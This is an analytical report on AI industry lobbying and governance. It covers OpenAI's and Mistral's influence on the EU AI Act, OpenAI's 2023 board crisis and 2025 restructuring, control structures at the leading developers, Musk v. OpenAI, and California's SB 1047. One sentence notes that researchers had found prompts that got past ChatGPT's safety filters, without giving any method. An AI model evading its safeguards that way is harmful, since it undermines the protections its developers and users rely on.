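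OpenAI's clearest success was on generated content. Benifei and his co-author wanted strict duties for deepfakes and AI-written editorial content because of "their potential for deception". OpenAI objected that the clause could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E inherently high risk, since both could in theory produce such content. When OpenAI quoted the clause, it left out the conditions that the text be "complex" and the human input "limited". Even with those limits, the clause would have covered much of what people wanted from a language model, since it named news articles, novels and scripts. The adopted high-risk list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has no equivalent clause. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, when Perrigo showed her the white paper.

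OpenAI's request about safety updates failed, although it had one of the better public-interest arguments in the paper. OpenAI wanted to correct, for example, a model's handling of new kinds of hate speech without waiting for another assessment, and offered to withdraw any update that caused harm. The rule on the European Commission's *Article 43* page contains no such exception. OpenAI had less at stake here because, as it acknowledged in a footnote, the rule might not affect it at all as a supplier of general-purpose systems.

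OpenAI did not think that tasks such as drafting a job description or an exam question for a person to edit should count as high risk. The exception in the adopted Act covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to work a person has already finished, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. It never covers systems that profile people, and a provider who relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

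The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) were open for comment in May 2026, three months after the legal deadline for the final guidelines. Examples of the exception on the Commission's *Education and vocational training* page include software that checks a teacher's exam for errors and a tool that suggests questions for assessing whether a student is ready for a course. Both are close to what OpenAI had in mind. The Commission's *Employment* page still treats targeted job advertising as high risk, because it affects who hears about a vacancy.

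The result on general-purpose systems is harder to classify, because OpenAI avoided the high-risk label but acquired duties that it had not proposed in 2022. In December 2022, three months after OpenAI asked for the misuse clause to be removed, the Council adopted a negotiating position that kept it. Negotiators removed the clause only later, when they replaced the whole article with separate rules for models. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the rules require developers to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

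### Did OpenAI cause the changes, and were they bad?

Google and Microsoft had already lobbied the EU with much the same argument as OpenAI, that the strictest duties should fall on companies that chose to put AI to a high-risk use. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor. Even if the lobbying worked, it is therefore hard to say which company's efforts were responsible.

Governments were moving in the same direction too. In October 2022 the U.S. government commented on a Czech draft under which a listed system counted as high risk if its output was "not purely accessory" to a decision. The Americans welcomed wording that further clarified the phrase, so the phrase itself was older. The Council was thus already building an exception for minor uses at about the time the white paper arrived. (The American comments are not fully independent evidence, because American companies had every opportunity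 to brief their own government.)

Perrigo describes the June 2023 text as final, but it was Parliament's position before negotiations with the Council. His main finding still holds for the 2024 law, which doesn't treat general-purpose models as high risk in themselves. The documents don't show that any official changed a clause because of OpenAI, so under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, they establish what the company intended but not that it caused the result.

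Chander and Leufer think the companies diluted the law. Chander said that OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI to mask a financial interest. Leufer summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate", and complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to have them made a legal minimum. Leufer's criticism fits the request on general-purpose systems well, because OpenAI already took the kinds of measures that would have earned the exemption, and the draft wording let it decide how often to look for misuse and which safeguards were reasonable.

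It is less convincing on generated content. An AI-written novel can deceive a reader, but a label addresses that more directly than duties designed for software that selects students or employees. Some critics outside the companies also thought parts of the drafts were unworkable. Alex Engler of Brookings (2022) criticised the Council's general-purpose rules as harmful. ETCentric's *EU's AI Act Could Present Dangers for Open-Source Coders* (2022) summarises the concern that volunteers and small projects would have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation and cybersecurity. Large technology companies help to fund Brookings, but an argument about volunteers was not the one they most needed.

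The changes OpenAI wanted varied in merit. Removing the clause on generated content looks like a correction. The exception for minor uses is defensible, though much depends on how honestly providers apply it to themselves. The exemption for general-purpose providers would have weakened the law, and it did not pass in OpenAI's wording.

OpenAI continued to brief officials, and in March 2023 it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission. It said that instructions could make the system refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Companies choose what to show in a demonstration, and Perrigo points out that researchers had already found prompts that got past the filters.

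### Mistral and the three governments

In June 2023 Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of "foundation models", its name for large general-purpose models. The heaviest resistance came from Europe. Executives of more than 150 European companies signed an open letter that month warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022, helped to organise the letter. By then he advised and held shares in Mistral, a start-up founded in Paris that spring. O warned that the law could kill the company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the EU should regulate products rather than the underlying models.

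In November, France, Germany and Italy adopted a very similar position. Table.Media, which obtained their joint paper, reported in *AI Act* (2023) that the three governments opposed statutory rules for foundation models and wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which briefly describe what a model does and how it performs. They would face no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). TechInformed quoted the governments' reasoning that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

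Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had pressed for this, and critics at the time blamed them for it. The similarity between Mensch's argument and the governments' is stronger evidence of Mistral's influence than a shared dislike of regulation would be. But the French and German governments had their own reason to want a European competitor to OpenAI. American companies had also been making the argument about applications for over a year, so the governments need not have got it from Mistral.

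O's change of role invites suspicion. He was still a minister when the French presidency proposed bringing general-purpose systems into the law, and 18 months later he was helping a company resist rules on them. The proposal may never have been his own view, since a presidency's draft is a compromise among governments, or he may have changed his mind for the reasons he gave. In either case, he knew the officials who were deciding and stood to gain from their decision.

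The joint paper quickly drew opposition. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman, and Benifei told Reuters that the dismissal showed "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (carried by Fortune as *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*, 2023). Governments were not united, as the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, also called for strict rules. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in Washington, asked the EU not to "gut" the law. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be a historic failure.

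Negotiators reached a deal in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model has the duties described above. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to *GPAI models*. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the EU threshold as having systemic risk, and can change that threshold as technology develops.

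The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated two days before the deal, exempted open, freely downloadable models from most duties, but not from those on copyright and training data or the extra ones for systemic risk. The final law follows the same pattern. The exemption suited Mistral, whose published models were free to download and well below the threshold for systemic risk, which GPT-4 probably exceeded.

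Mistral and the three governments therefore lost on the main point, because the law has binding duties and fines. Part of their idea survived in the law's use of codes of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The threshold and the open-model exemption also helped Mistral, but both had other supporters. Critics had been asking for relief for open-source developers since 2022, and a regulator worried about catastrophic risk would also choose a threshold that puts the heaviest duties on the largest models.

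In February 2024, after the member states had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in the company. Several members of Parliament felt misled, since Mistral's supporters had asked for lighter rules in the name of European independence. The investment makes the distinction between European and American lobbying look less clear than it had in the negotiations, though it was small and doesn't show that Microsoft was behind the earlier campaign.

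### The code of practice

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the two documents the Commission issued in the weeks before: a code of practice with measures developers could take to comply, and guidelines on who had to comply with what.

Independent experts wrote the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts, and the model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. In March 2025 several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act complained that the latest draft diluted the law by making it voluntary for developers to assess some risks, including discrimination.

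The companies' responses varied more than their earlier lobbying had:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code.
- xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the copyright provisions.
- Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta still had to comply with the law after refusing to sign the code. According to the European Commission's page, a developer that does not sign has to satisfy the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. The Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026, so Meta's refusal carried little risk in the first year. The companies' different responses to the code are evidence against treating the industry as one lobby. Google signed while complaining that the rules could slow AI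 in Europe, and Mistral signed although it had fought this kind of binding law less than two years before.

### The digital omnibus

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Within days, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In November the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems only, as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws.

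Parliament and the Council adopted the AI part in July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The National Law Review gives the new dates:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as employment and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
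| General-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |

The Commission gave up a position it had defended in public, which is some evidence that the companies had an effect. But the Commission also had a practical reason. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Companies would have had to obey detailed rules without the standards meant to show them how. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had also called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and the American government was pressing the EU to loosen its digital laws. The regulation's recitals mention consultations with "stakeholders", who wanted help with compliance, but do not name them.

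Some of the other amendments reduce what companies have to do. Employers must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes software for convenience or efficiency from the high-risk category, even when it runs inside a regulated product. Lawmakers also added duties by banning systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and systems whose providers have not taken reasonable precautions against such output. That ban covers developers of general-purpose image generators and is hard to explain as a favour to them.

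Frontier developers gained less from the omnibus than the manufacturers, banks and employers that use their models. The rules on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own model, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A single regulator is convenient for a large company, but that regulator may be better equipped than 27 national ones to challenge the company.

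Providers of generative AI systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to label their output as artificial, four months longer than the original law allowed, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. OpenAI had recommended labelling in 2022 as a sufficient answer to deepfakes and disinformation.

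## Who can overrule the head of an AI company: OpenAI's board crisis and restructuring

A government that relies on a company's promises needs to know whether anyone inside the company can hold its leader to them. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI's board could. At a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco on 22 June, he was asked whether the world should trust him. He said it shouldn't, because "no one person should be trusted here", and added that he had no shares with extra votes (Robison, 2023). Fast Company Middle East printed the rest of his answer: "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

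Altman had been making the same case on his world tour, where he presented OpenAI's unusual structure, a business inside a nonprofit, as protection against reckless development, according to *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023). Five months after the conference, the board fired him.

### The dismissal and return, 17 to 21 November 2023

The nonprofit's board controlled the business and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not to investors. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Any four directors could dismiss the chief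 executive without asking anyone else.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman as chief executive. The board's statement said that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, as Fortune (2023) reported, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Three senior researchers followed him, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

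By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. Altman later told Bloomberg that he was almost immediately asked to come back, Quartz reported. He spent part of Sunday negotiating at OpenAI's offices, but that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, in place of Murati. Altman said this was when he got angriest. Before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

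Nadella then extended the offer to everyone at OpenAI. He told Bloomberg that if any of them wanted to go elsewhere, "we want them to come to Microsoft" (Fortune, 2023). On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed three days after voting for the dismissal and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in it.

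Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Altman returned without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024, and accepted an outside investigation into the events.

### Why the board could not make its decision last

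The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without the people who sided with him.

A mass resignation is usually hard to organise because the first people to leave risk their income and cannot take the company's models or computers with them. Microsoft removed most of that risk because it promised the staff jobs, owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. The staff could have resumed much the same work there within months. The board had nobody to replace them with and no other supplier that could quickly provide as much computing power. New investors were unlikely to rescue a company that was losing its researchers.

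Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The letter is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the staff trusted Altman. Employees could have signed it out of loyalty, to protect the value of their shares, or because nearly everyone around them had signed.

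According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. In principle, that was a reasonable position for a charity devoted to safe AI, which might prefer no OpenAI to a dangerous one. But closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work, because its researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders and had no such mission.

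Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, recalled Altman's earlier reassurance that the board could fire him. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Ord told Guest and Meaker. When an interviewer brought up the same remark in January 2024, Altman answered, "The board did that," according to Fortune (2024). The board did have the legal power to fire him, but Ord's point was that a safeguard has to hold for more than a few days.

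### The case against the directors

The directors may also have done the job badly. They dismissed the best-known executive in the industry without preparing the staff or the main investor, and without arranging a lasting successor. They accused him of a lack of candour but would not say what he had concealed. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told Fortune that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". Pushing hundreds of researchers towards a purely commercial company was a poor way to fulfil any duty to OpenAI's mission. On this view, the employees provided a useful check because they had seen Altman at work and overruled four people who had misjudged the situation.

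Altman offered a milder version of this criticism in January 2024. He said OpenAI had known that its board was too small and lacked experience, but had "sort of just neglected" the problem in such a wild year (Chan and Keaten, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’*). As a member of that board, he was partly responsible for the neglect.

The new directors hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. It concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had followed a breakdown of trust and had not resulted from worries about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and the directors who commissioned the investigation had gained their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back.

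In a podcast two months later, Toner said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, Shibu reported. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that they had planned the dismissal in secret because they expected him to undermine them if he found out. If her account is accurate, the board faced the same information asymmetry as an outside regulator.

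Her examples would have been far more useful on 17 November, when the staff were deciding whom to believe, and might have divided them. But even a better-prepared board would have had to negotiate with Microsoft, which owned the data centres.

### The 2025 restructuring

State officials had more success than the directors in overruling OpenAI's management. In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated social purpose alongside profit. Investors wanted ordinary shares because the existing structure capped their returns. The first version of the plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

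OpenAI needed to satisfy two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it held its assets. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

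Jennings' office credits this change to pressure from the two attorneys general. The office's own press release is weak evidence of its influence, but OpenAI also wrote that it had made several changes as a result of its discussions with the attorneys general. The company was also under pressure from former employees and charities, who had campaigned against the first plan, and from Musk, who was suing to stop it. Only the attorneys general could have gone to court on behalf of the public.

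The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. These percentages describe who would receive the profits. They do not determine who chooses the board, because the foundation has a special class of shares for that purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware announcement set out the main conditions:

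- Only the foundation may appoint the company's directors, and it may also remove them.
- The company cannot be sold, change its mission or issue new shares that vote on directors without the foundation's written approval (apart from some shares issued in acquisitions).
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
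- The foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a director of the company.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of the state. California may hire experts to review the proposal and charge the foundation for their work.

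The committee's power to delay a model may prove more useful than the power to dismiss Altman. Delaying one model would annoy staff and customers, but few people would resign over it, so the committee could act without putting the whole company at risk. An empty threat would therefore be less likely to stop the committee.

It is harder to believe that the foundation is independent. When the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Altman. The attorneys general required only Kolter and one other foundation director to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to find the second. The remaining directors sit on both boards, so they supervise themselves. California's remedy for this conflict is annual training on the directors' duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

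Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit's board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman. The failure of that attempt supports Weissman's conclusion more strongly than the lack of evidence he cited.

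Receiving notice of a change does not give California the power to veto it, but the state keeps its ordinary powers over charities and can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. California also relied on information from OpenAI, and Attorney General Bonta expressly reserved the right to reconsider if that information was incomplete. Bonta was supervising a charity whose business his state badly wanted to keep. The agreement opens with statements about the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to California, and its first commitment is that both headquarters will stay there.

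Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from it. In a dispute with Microsoft, OpenAI's board could now turn to more suppliers than the old directors could in 2023, but it would also have a much larger contract to honour.

### Control at the other developers

The other leading developers distribute control in different ways. In the table, "outsiders" means investors who are neither founders nor employees. The OpenAI entry describes the company after its restructuring, and the Anthropic entry is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before its share sale closed.

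| Developer | Who can remove the leader? | Do outsiders have a vote? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | Not on the appointment of directors |
| Anthropic | The board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of it | Yes, but the founders' 50.1% outvotes them |
| Google DeepMind | Google's management. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a narrow majority of votes in its parent, Alphabet | Yes, as a minority |
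| Meta | Formally the board, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect it | Yes, as a minority |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Formally SpaceX's board, but Elon Musk holds most of the votes that elect it | Yes, as a minority |

Hassabis is the easiest of these leaders to remove, because he runs one part of a larger company. Zuckerberg and Musk are the hardest to remove. Their boards can object to a decision, but at the next election a single shareholder can vote out a director who persists. A promise of board oversight, such as the one in the White House accord of September 2026, therefore means less at companies like these.

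At Anthropic, the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders, who control the general shareholder vote, elect the other three. The trustees are not directors, which is an advantage over OpenAI's overlapping boards. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and can renew their one-year terms without limit. Neither the founders nor the public can vote a trustee out, so the trust is independent of management but accountable to almost no one.

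Anthropic's trust also has only indirect power. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the company's filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees cannot stop the release of a model, but they can choose directors who might. Those directors must balance the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects with its public purpose, whereas OpenAI's directors must put shareholders' interests aside on safety questions.

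The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's trust would win a serious dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The employees' power comes from a separate class of shares, which excludes the founders and carries votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving employees tie-breaking votes. Anthropic's staff have in writing some of the power that OpenAI's staff could exercise in 2023 only by threatening to resign.

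The seven founders decide how their special share votes only if most of them agree. Otherwise, Lichtenberg reports, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. No single founder therefore has control like Zuckerberg's. But a founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and keep their say, so the founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own.

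Anthropic's suppliers would also matter in a crisis, even though they have no votes. Zinner puts the company's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due within a year. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to finance the payments for it and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026. The contracts set when Anthropic can draw on such financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that no supplier is known to have used these rights as pressure, but Nadella had not used Microsoft's position against OpenAI's board before the weekend of the 2023 crisis either. Anthropic has several suppliers, however, and after the share sale it has far more cash than OpenAI had in 2023, so its board could withstand a walkout for longer.

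### The founders' emails and Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had worried about this problem from the beginning. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's AI work. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary the following year. Musk first sued OpenAI in 2024, and the dispute made years of private emails public.

In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman suggested to Musk that five people, including the two of them, should govern the technology. He thought whoever ran the research team probably should not be one of the five. Contrary to this advice, Altman later served as both chief executive and a director of OpenAI. The founders' main fear at the time of the proposal was Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk wrote in 2016 that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule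 the world philosophy".

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more money than donations could provide, and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Musk wanted initial control, which he said would shrink quickly as the board grew. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that the proposed terms gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. They argued that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked how AGI fitted with his political goals.

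Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed themselves to the nonprofit. The talks collapsed.

These emails are better evidence of what the founders believed than anything they told legislators, because they wrote them privately. But the founders were also bargaining over shares and job titles, and warning Musk about dictatorship was a good argument for giving him less of the company. Each founder saw the danger in someone else's control much more quickly than the danger in his own. Still, Sutskever and Brockman recognized early that the structure mattered, and they looked at what it would let Musk do rather than accept his assurance that he did not want to control AGI. Six years later, Sutskever voted to remove Altman, and Brockman resigned in protest at the vote.

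The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer told the jury the defendants "stole a charity", and that Musk testified OpenAI had used his donations to create an $800 billion company. Musk asked for $134 billion in damages and a return to the nonprofit structure. He had founded xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, in 2023, so he had an obvious commercial interest in the second request, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. By the time of the trial, he also had the kind of voting control over his own AI company that Sutskever and Brockman had refused him at OpenAI.

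In May the jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Four weeks later a judge dismissed a separate case in which xAI had accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). The May verdict left the 2025 restructuring in place, so directors appointed by the foundation still have the power to dismiss Altman.

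## State AI safety laws in the US and the campaign to override them

California's attorney general could impose conditions on OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the company. No charity controlled the other frontier developers, and in early 2024 no American statute dealt specifically with the dangers of the most capable models. That February, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to address those dangers. It is the best-documented American case of companies influencing the text of AI legislation, because their letters, the amendments and the governor's veto message are all public. Two narrower state laws followed in 2025, while the Trump administration and much of the industry tried to stop states from making such laws.

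### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who adapted someone else's model with further training ("fine-tuning") became responsible for the result only if the extra computing power cost more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. A developer had duties at each stage:

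- **Before training**, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol describing how it would test the model and manage the risks.
- **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of one.
- **Afterwards**, it had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

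If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that just met the cost threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

### Anthropic's requests

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the committee considering SB 1047 that it would support the bill only if the committee made a long list of changes. It objected most to the state punishing companies for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had published the industry's first safety protocol of this kind less than a year earlier, and found many ambiguities when it first applied the protocol to a product. It feared that officials with no experience of building AI models would write poor practices into law.

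Anthropic proposed that companies write and publish their own protocols, and that the state mainly punish dishonesty about them. If a catastrophe happened partly because a protocol was inadequate, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's attack, but that an AI developer is different because it can train its model to refuse to help.

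The table compares some of its requests with SB 1047 as the legislature passed it and with SB 53, the law California adopted a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency and a new board kept some of its powers | No new regulator |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly. The attorney general could still seek court orders | Largely. The duties mainly concern disclosure, reporting and honesty |
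| Make the quality of a protocol count towards liability after a catastrophe | Yes | No such clause |
| Remove criminal penalties for false statements | Yes | Civil penalties only |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No | No such checks |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | No | Removed |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
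| Exclude military and intelligence operations | No | Excludes lawful federal activity |

Wiener made most of the changes on 15 August. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain, and Amodei did not explicitly ask Newsom to sign.

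It is harder to say how many of the changes Anthropic caused. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter warning that the bill could send developers to jail, and that Wiener had told founders in July he was open to dropping the new regulator. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. The clause on the quality of protocols is better evidence of Anthropic's influence, because Anthropic had proposed it in specific terms three weeks earlier. The $10 million limit for fine-tuning is also better evidence, because the same figure appears in Anthropic's letter.

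Other amendments strengthened the bill by making the state's rules for auditors binding and expanding the board from five members to nine. Wiener acknowledged that he had not made every change requested, but said he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, described the changes as loosening legal liability. It overstated them when it wrote that the attorney general could now sue only after a catastrophe, since the final text allowed penalties for an imminent danger and court orders before any harm. The public still lost some protection, because the state could no longer fine a company for careless testing that happened to do no damage. Anthropic had little to fear from a law requiring a protocol it already had, but it is unlikely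 that the company only wanted a light law, because it volunteered to share liability for other people's crimes.

### The opponents, Musk and the veto

OpenAI opposed the bill outright in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI (2024) argued that risks such as biological weapons were matters of national security, which federal agencies understood best. It also argued that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, since OpenAI objected to California enforcing safety protocols but hardly discussed what the protocols had to contain.

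Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could refuse to license a model. SB 1047 was less strict than that, though it was a state bill. In its letter, OpenAI supported three federal bills that would have backed a federal AI safety institute, research computing and AI education, but none of them would have replaced the provisions it was asking Wiener to give up.

Meta, which publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, argued that developers would stop doing this if they could be liable for whatever strangers did with their models. This is a serious argument because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. The amendments partly addressed this concern by limiting liability to harms that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled. Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop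 AI.

Musk surprised many people by supporting SB 1047 on 26 August. He called the decision "a tough call" but said that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). The bill would probably have applied to his own company, xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. It would also have applied to OpenAI, which he was suing. One of xAI's advisers, Dan Hendrycks, ran the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backed the bill (Fortune, 2024).

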